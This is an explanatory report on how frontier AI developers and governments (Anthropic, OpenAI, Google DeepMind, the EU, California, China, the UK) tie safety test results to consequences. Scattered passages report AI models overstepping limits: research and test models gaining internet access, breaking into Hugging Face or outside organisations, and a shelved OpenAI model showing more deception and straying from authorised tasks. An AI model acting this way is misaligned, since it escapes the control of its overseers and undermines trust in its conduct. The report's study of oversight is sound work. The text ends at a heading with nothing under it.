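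The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to check first that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to announce the change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) added safety cases, or evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

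The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI research and for models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level that calls for safeguards, staff write a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before general release. Google DeepMind presents its security measures as recommendations for the whole field, because securing one company's model does little good if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal.

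Some laws now oblige developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company still writes its own.

### From the 2023 pledge to the first activation

Anthropic's first policy linked levels of ability to "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which were increasingly strict sets of safeguards. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The company defined the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

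Holden Karnofsky developed the idea behind such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls wanting the policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, but a company that used it was supposed to say openly that its work was no longer safe.

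Williams and Freund show that Anthropic put an escape clause in a footnote and later widened it. In 2023, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives little indication of this, and still describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

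Anthropic had some small lapses in its first year under the policy. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation, and the tests in one domain could not establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the added risk minimal, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. It had reasonable grounds for both changes, since the short interval had led to rushed testing and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. In the same update, Anthropic turned its threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive unaided into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it first set, didn't need the stricter safeguards.

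In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. But it had no proof that the risk was high, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky thought there was still no compelling evidence that it was. Anthropic had therefore accepted extra work because of an ambiguous result. Engineers had to build filters into its products and keep them running cheaply, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and companies offering Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

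Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have built the safeguards without something very like the policy, because so many busy departments had to cooperate. He is defending a project he helped create, but his account is specific and is the best evidence that a threshold written in advance can change what a company does. The threshold worked by giving everyone the same target. The pledge to pause went untested because Anthropic built the safeguards.

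On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Karnofsky says some of his colleagues had believed they were supposed to stop such employees, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Both arguments may be right, but Anthropic could change the standard without outside approval, whereas a power company that found a licence condition unrealistic would have to convince its regulator.

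### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, keeping the safeguards already in place but dropping the commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of ambiguous evidence, an unhelpful political climate and safeguards too hard for one company to build.

The ambiguity was worst in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. On the safeguards, Anthropic cited the research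 organisation RAND, which had described its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also described a collective action problem like the one in the two-lab game. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

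Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He objects to the pledge for a more practical reason. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach levels where the old policy, as most people understood it, required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. He thought a company that stopped alone without compelling evidence of danger would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, but he did not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

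The old policy also gave Anthropic the same reason to avoid bad results that legal penalties would. Karnofsky felt this pressure distorting the company's risk assessments, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work. This is a strong criticism of the old policy, but Anthropic could have responded to it by keeping the consequence and letting someone else make the assessment, instead of reducing the consequence so that its own assessors could be more candid.

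Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people who believed it. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression, but points out that it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. He objects to people treating the policy as a "sacred cow".

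Anthropic can reasonably defend the wording of its pledge, because anyone could read the escape clause. Its conduct is harder to defend. People who trusted the company because they thought it had bound itself needed a correction in 2023 or 2024, when they could still have discounted the pledge. They did not get a clear one until the company was withdrawing the pledge.

### What replaced it

The new policy relies mainly on public disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as non-binding. If a competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it.

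Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to like it more after studying it closely. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought the company could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and honestly explain why, and they preferred the last option. They also valued the reports on internal models, which can be dangerous before they are released to customers.

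Williams and Freund still had substantial worries. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it could have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Anthropic would also set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose most of its own redactions. They suggested fairly modest additions, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deployed models above a certain capability.

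One of the goals Anthropic set in its roadmap in February was to build an internal system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This fits Karnofsky's view that ambitious but achievable goals motivate a company better than distant ideals do. However, a company that chooses its own goals can leave out a necessary safeguard that it doesn't expect to achieve.

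### Reaching the research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much a company can reinterpret a limit as its models approach it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

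Anthropic still accepted some scrutiny despite the doubt. It had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable new models, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day.

Anthropic then reworded the higher threshold twice. In April it clarified that AI had to double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. Both changes have a sensible rationale, but they also narrowed what could count as crossing the threshold.

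"Double the rate" is a demanding standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency produce a ninefold gain in a year. At double the rate, the company would make two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. With the numbers in Anthropic's example, that factor gives a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold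 for a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

Current measurements are too imprecise to settle so small a difference. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's wider study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In the same example, that range corresponds to a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' study, thought the threshold already looked crossed. With evidence this uncertain, the decision depends heavily on who makes it.

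Anthropic made this statement on 10 November 2026 in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its share sale. Zinner quotes the company as having determined that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it kept some of its forecasts confidential, so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

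The threshold is based on one in the old policy. By Karnofsky's account, people expected Anthropic to need protection against state-backed attackers at that earlier threshold. Without that protection, the old policy would have required the company to pause or invoke its escape clause. The new policy required it to continue its security projects, logging and alignment tests, and to report on them. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

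The episode gives some support to the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had to, based on a forecast. It might have been much slower to do so if the declaration had stopped its work. The filing complicates this reading, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. Still, Anthropic seems to have found it easier to be candid once doing so had fewer drawbacks, and by then the declaration had little direct effect on what the company was allowed to do.

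### Holding back without a written threshold

Companies sometimes delay or restrict their models. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, though no threshold in the company's policy required this. The earlier version of the policy had listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 had removed that listing. Anthropic's leaders decided that the model was too dangerous for general release at the time, and the policy played little part in their decision, although it was meant to identify such dangers in advance.

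Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei, replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, cited the delay of Mythos as evidence that Anthropic accepts costs for safety. Amodei also acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision he listed. A restricted release does signal to customers that a model is unusually powerful, but it still loses sales, and the restriction is real even if the company's motives are mixed.

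In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei attributed the delay of at least six weeks to higher standards the company had set for itself, and denied that any incident had prompted it. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies.

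The delay came in the same month as the announcement about automated research, which may have influenced it, but the policy did not require Anthropic to wait. Anthropic's prospectus had also given investors little reason to expect a delay. In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown by Anthropic alone, apart from letting independent evaluators work inside the company. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident of safety and human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That promise is close to the pledge the company had dropped in February. The new promise has no threshold or procedure, so an outsider would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

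OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to a test result stopping a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, planned for launch in October, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Some standard therefore contributed to the decision, but it was OpenAI's own. The dangers listed in the April 2025 framework were mainly capabilities, such as helping with weapons, rather than a tendency to deceive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

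OpenAI paused training twice, for different reasons. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. After the incident, the company decided what to stop and when to restart. Rules about releases would not have covered the incident, because the model was still in research.

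In these decisions, judgement had an advantage over written thresholds because nobody had to predict the exact danger years ahead. But the known delays lasted weeks, well short of the four months Larkspur needed, and the companies decided when to end them.

### How well companies keep their commitments

Case histories tend to cover decisions that companies chose to publicise, so systematic scoring is useful. In July 2023, the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as security, outside testing and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest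 on protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Those figures measure compliance that the public could see. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how, so a zero is weak evidence of poor security, but it does mean the public could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. The scores are also dated, since they cover promises made under an earlier administration about much weaker models.

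In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most of the companies had neither quantified the risk they would accept nor specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

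The low scores depend partly on a standard borrowed from industries with decades of accident data, which AI developers lack. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because a company can write one without accident data. When Anthropic gave up its pledge in version 3.0 two months later, it moved towards what most of its competitors already did. The grades cover only documents, so they can't show whether a company with a vague framework behaves worse than one with a precise framework.

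### The White House accord

Companies made their most recent promises in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers monitoring, outside assessments and board committees. On 3 December they agreed on dates for the work, but a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

The accord improves on a company's own framework in one respect, because several rivals made the same promises at the same time. None has to fear bearing the burden alone, and each has a reason to watch the others. Shared dates make a failure easier to notice. The outside assessors could also give a board bad news that its own staff had played down.

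But the company's board still decides what counts as fixing a shortcoming, and the company would lose money from a delay. If the assessors reported in March that Larkspur could break into a water utility, the company's board committee could order four months of repairs or accept a new filter and a promise to keep monitoring. No public authority could overrule the committee under the accord.

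## Laws in force that attach consequences to test results

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under EU law to test a frontier model whether or not the developer agrees, and to make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Nobody can overrule a company's board in this way under the White House accord. California's milder law requires developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. China requires public chatbots to meet set pass rates before launch, but these mostly concern the content of their answers.

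### From a test to an order in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks. Larkspur's ability to break into water utilities would count as cyber offence.

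Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission's AI Office to run its own tests when a developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Office must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can request access to the model, including its source code.

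*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, sets out what that access can include. The Commission can ask for the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, so the developer can't collect the test questions and train the next model on them. These rules address most of the complaints about AISI's access. Larkspur's developer could not supply only the public version, with every safeguard switched on, if the Commission asked for more.

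If the tests go badly, Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. It can ask the developer to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This third measure is the harshest, but it doesn't require an evaluation to have raised such concern; the Commission only has to find it necessary and appropriate. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still want strong evidence before it upheld a recall. The Act sets no capability threshold at which a model must stop, so Larkspur's seven successes in twenty would not oblige the Commission to take any particular action.

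Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores a request for these measures, so compliance is not optional. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the Act's text applies the 3% maximum to those refusals too.

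Whether the maximum fine would deter a developer depends on the company's size. If a delay would cost Larkspur's developer €50 million and the Commission were certain to impose the maximum, the fine would exceed the cost of waiting once the company's turnover passed about €1.7 billion (50 million ÷ 0.03). By Christoph's estimate, the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion. A small company with an unusually capable model might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay the release. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which could accumulate until a company complied, but it sets no rate for them.

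Timing is a bigger difficulty, because Larkspur's developer plans to launch in five weeks and the Act does not require it to wait for the Commission's approval. If the AI Office is still testing on launch day, the release goes ahead. The Commission's July regulation offers a faster route, which is the closest the EU has to a power to stop a frontier model before its release. In urgent cases that threaten serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

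Developers may be able to challenge this emergency power. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission used procedural rules to give itself a new power. The power also requires an apparent breach of the Act, not just danger. That requirement may matter less in practice, because a developer that releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards has probably failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks.

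Four days after the Commission adopted that regulation, the EU published the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. The amendments left the powers to test, restrict and fine intact, but the AI Office now also supervises AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group.

### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills part of that gap. A developer that signs it promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and reassess them, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

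This is an if-then commitment in which the company still chooses the condition. The code asks each developer to define levels of risk in measurable terms, explain why it considers a given level acceptable and leave a margin for error. One company could therefore set its limit at five successful attacks on a water utility in twenty attempts, and another at fifteen. Both would have to show their reasoning to the AI Office, since signatories send it their frameworks and a report on each model. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

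Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to prove its compliance in some other way. Christoph expects companies outside the code to get more requests for information.

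A signatory that released Larkspur in breach of its own criteria would not automatically have broken the Act. But it would have lost its easiest way of showing compliance, and the Commission would have the company's own written description of the risk as unacceptable. That is more than the public got when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The criteria share a weakness with that pledge, though, because a company that expects its model to fail them can write looser ones.

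### The first four months of enforcement

So far the Commission has used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

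OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn the most attention because, during testing last summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and one of Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews reporting that both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office then sent formal requests.

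Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet announced its own test under Article 92 or an order to restrict a model.

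The two cases may settle how early in a model's life the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around it by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about an accident inside a laboratory, however serious, unless the developer went on to sell the model. The exemption is harder to reconcile with other parts of the system, because developers have to notify the Commission while a model is still in development, and the July regulation is based on the assumption that the Commission can act before a launch.

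The AI Office also prefers to start with talks. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expected to hold more of them after August. If a developer offers during these talks to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. That might be the best available result for Larkspur, because the developer would agree to four months of repairs, breaking the agreement would have legal consequences, and both sides would avoid years in court. But the talks might also produce a vague promise that the Commission accepts because it lacks the staff to argue.

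Staff numbers limit what the AI Office can do. In July it had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, Soares reports. The Commission wanted 38 more for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 budget. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

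The EU's law on large online platforms gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect in August 2023, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. Platforms still changed their behaviour once they saw that the Commission was serious, and it is reasonable to hope that AI developers will too. But a regulator that needs a year to reach a decision will rarely act in time to affect a release five weeks away.

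### Enforceable promises in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write and publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, test for catastrophic risk and decide on safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

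The law also requires the company to follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a previously voluntary commitment legally enforceable, but the state does not decide what the company commits to.

Two developers could therefore release the same model after the same test, and only one of them would break the law. Suppose the first developer's framework rules out releasing any model that succeeds in more than five of twenty attacks on a water utility until better safeguards are in place. Larkspur succeeds in seven, so releasing it without those safeguards is a violation. The second developer's framework only commits it to "consider the results carefully before deciding", so it can legally release Larkspur once it has done that.

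The first developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission, though SB 53 requires it to publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped its pledge to pause, citing reasons other than the law. Still, a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, and most frameworks were already vague about when development would stop.

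The penalty is small for companies of this size. If a four-month delay would cost the developer $50 million, it could release Larkspur, pay $1 million for a single violation and still save $49 million. But the attorney general might find several violations, and a lawsuit would embarrass the company in front of its customers and investors. SB 53 relies more on the threat of such a lawsuit than on the fine. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers, so a company that hid the seven successes would risk more than one that published them and released the model.

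New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have been the first American limit on release tied directly to danger, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

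No state can block a model under laws of this kind. Officials can ask a court, usually after the release, to punish a developer that ignored its framework or misled the public. The federal government has imposed the strongest restriction any American authority has placed on a frontier model, using export-control powers designed for other purposes.

### Acting before or after the evidence is in

California's lawmakers had a reason for leaving the content to companies. AI changes so fast that governments risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait for solid evidence. Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", and Bengio and colleagues had also made it central to their report.

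SB 53 is meant to resolve the dilemma by producing evidence faster. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they find. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues call this "trust but verify" and present the law as a first step that should inform stricter or better-targeted rules later.

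A calculation shows when this works. Suppose officials see an 8% chance that a new ability will cause 100 units of harm, and a strict rule costing 10 units would prevent all of it. Adopting the rule now looks premature, because the expected harm from doing nothing is only 8. A disclosure law costs 1 and reveals within a year whether the danger is real. Suppose also that a fifth of the harm would happen during that year, and that the legislature would adopt the strict rule as soon as the danger was confirmed. The expected total of costs and harm is then 1 + 0.08 × (20 + 10), or 3.4, which is much lower than under either alternative.

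The advantage disappears if nobody acts on the evidence, because the state then pays for disclosure and still suffers the harm. The expected cost is 1 + 8, or 9, which is worse than doing nothing. The advantage also disappears if the harm comes quickly. If nine-tenths of it happened in the first year, the expected cost would again be 9, because the strict rule would take effect too late to prevent much. An open-weight model that could break into water utilities would be close to this case, since nobody can withdraw the copies.

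The numbers are invented, but they show that "trust but verify" depends on a later decision that SB 53 cannot guarantee. It also depends on verification, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They are sympathetic to the approach. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California report that first proposed it and has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

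Their own account of the past year also weakens the case for waiting much longer. They point out that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so dangers that were hypothetical when California passed the law have now been documented. In the calculation, the strict rule becomes better than doing nothing if the chance of harm rises from 8% to above 10%. Disclosure followed by prompt action would still be better than the strict rule, but only for a government ready to act promptly.

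### China's pass rates

Of these jurisdictions, only China ties permission to launch to a numerical test score. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Officials then review the file and usually put their own questions to the model. If they refuse the filing, the service can't lawfully open to the public, and they can order it suspended if it launches anyway.

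The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and covers 31 risks. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000. The model must answer at least 90% of these acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which are sensitive but legitimate, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. People also check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

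The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge filings, so a company that misses its numerical thresholds should not expect to launch. Hundreds of services have gone through the process. This is good evidence that a government can enforce numerical thresholds on a large scale and that companies will build products to meet them.

The assessment mostly tests what a model says. The 31 risks include content that undermines the state or "socialist core values", discrimination, violations of privacy and the leaking of trade secrets. An examiner might ask Larkspur how to attack a water utility and record whether it refused. The standard does not require anyone to give Larkspur hacking tools and a simulated utility and see how far it gets, so Larkspur could pass every part of the assessment without anyone measuring or removing its dangerous ability. The rules also do not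 cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

Pass rates suit this kind of content, where one bad answer does limited damage and the average matters, but they work poorly for dangerous abilities. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with an attack and someone tries 20 phrasings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker would do better by learning from each refusal. A limit on dangerous capability would have to depend on what the model can do for the most determined user, which is much harder to sample than its answers to 1,000 questions.

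### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute that requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing or lets an authority stop its release. The regulator that Parliament's committees asked for does not exist yet. Data protection and online safety laws can apply to some uses of a model once it is available, but none of them applies because of a capability test result.

### The five grades applied

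China's system is hard to place on the scale from information only to automatic trigger. A low score on content tests comes close to stopping a launch automatically, but a high score on hacking tests has no set consequence. California's system also spans two grades because it combines disclosure with a legal duty for companies to follow the limits they chose.

| Regime | Who tests | What result counts | What an authority can do | Grade |
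|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses to | Serious concern about a systemic risk, with no fixed threshold | Require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Discretionary order |
| EU code of practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Risk above the level the developer called acceptable | Use the breach as evidence when enforcing the Act | Self-imposed limit with some legal backing |
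| California's SB 53, with similar laws in New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Mainly the developer | Whatever the developer's own framework makes decisive | Seek fines for breaking the framework or misleading the public; no power to block a model | Duty to disclose, plus an enforceable self-imposed limit |
| China's pre-launch assessment | The developer or a contractor, then the regulator | Pass rates, mostly for content | Refuse the filing or suspend the service | Close to an automatic trigger for content; none for dangerous capability |
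| United Kingdom | AISI, by agreement | None set in law | Advise the developer | Information only |

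## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and by the end of the evening nobody could use either of them. A research finding had led to this binding limit within days, although no law or policy had specified in advance that it would. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out using his new review of AI models as a basis for mandatory licensing.

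### The order of 2 June

Trump postponed an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The signed order allowed up to 30 days, and only if the developer chose to take part.

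Under section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Officials therefore could not base licensing on the new review, but the Commerce Department could still use an older statute. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company would struggle to sue the government for breaking the promise.

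### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

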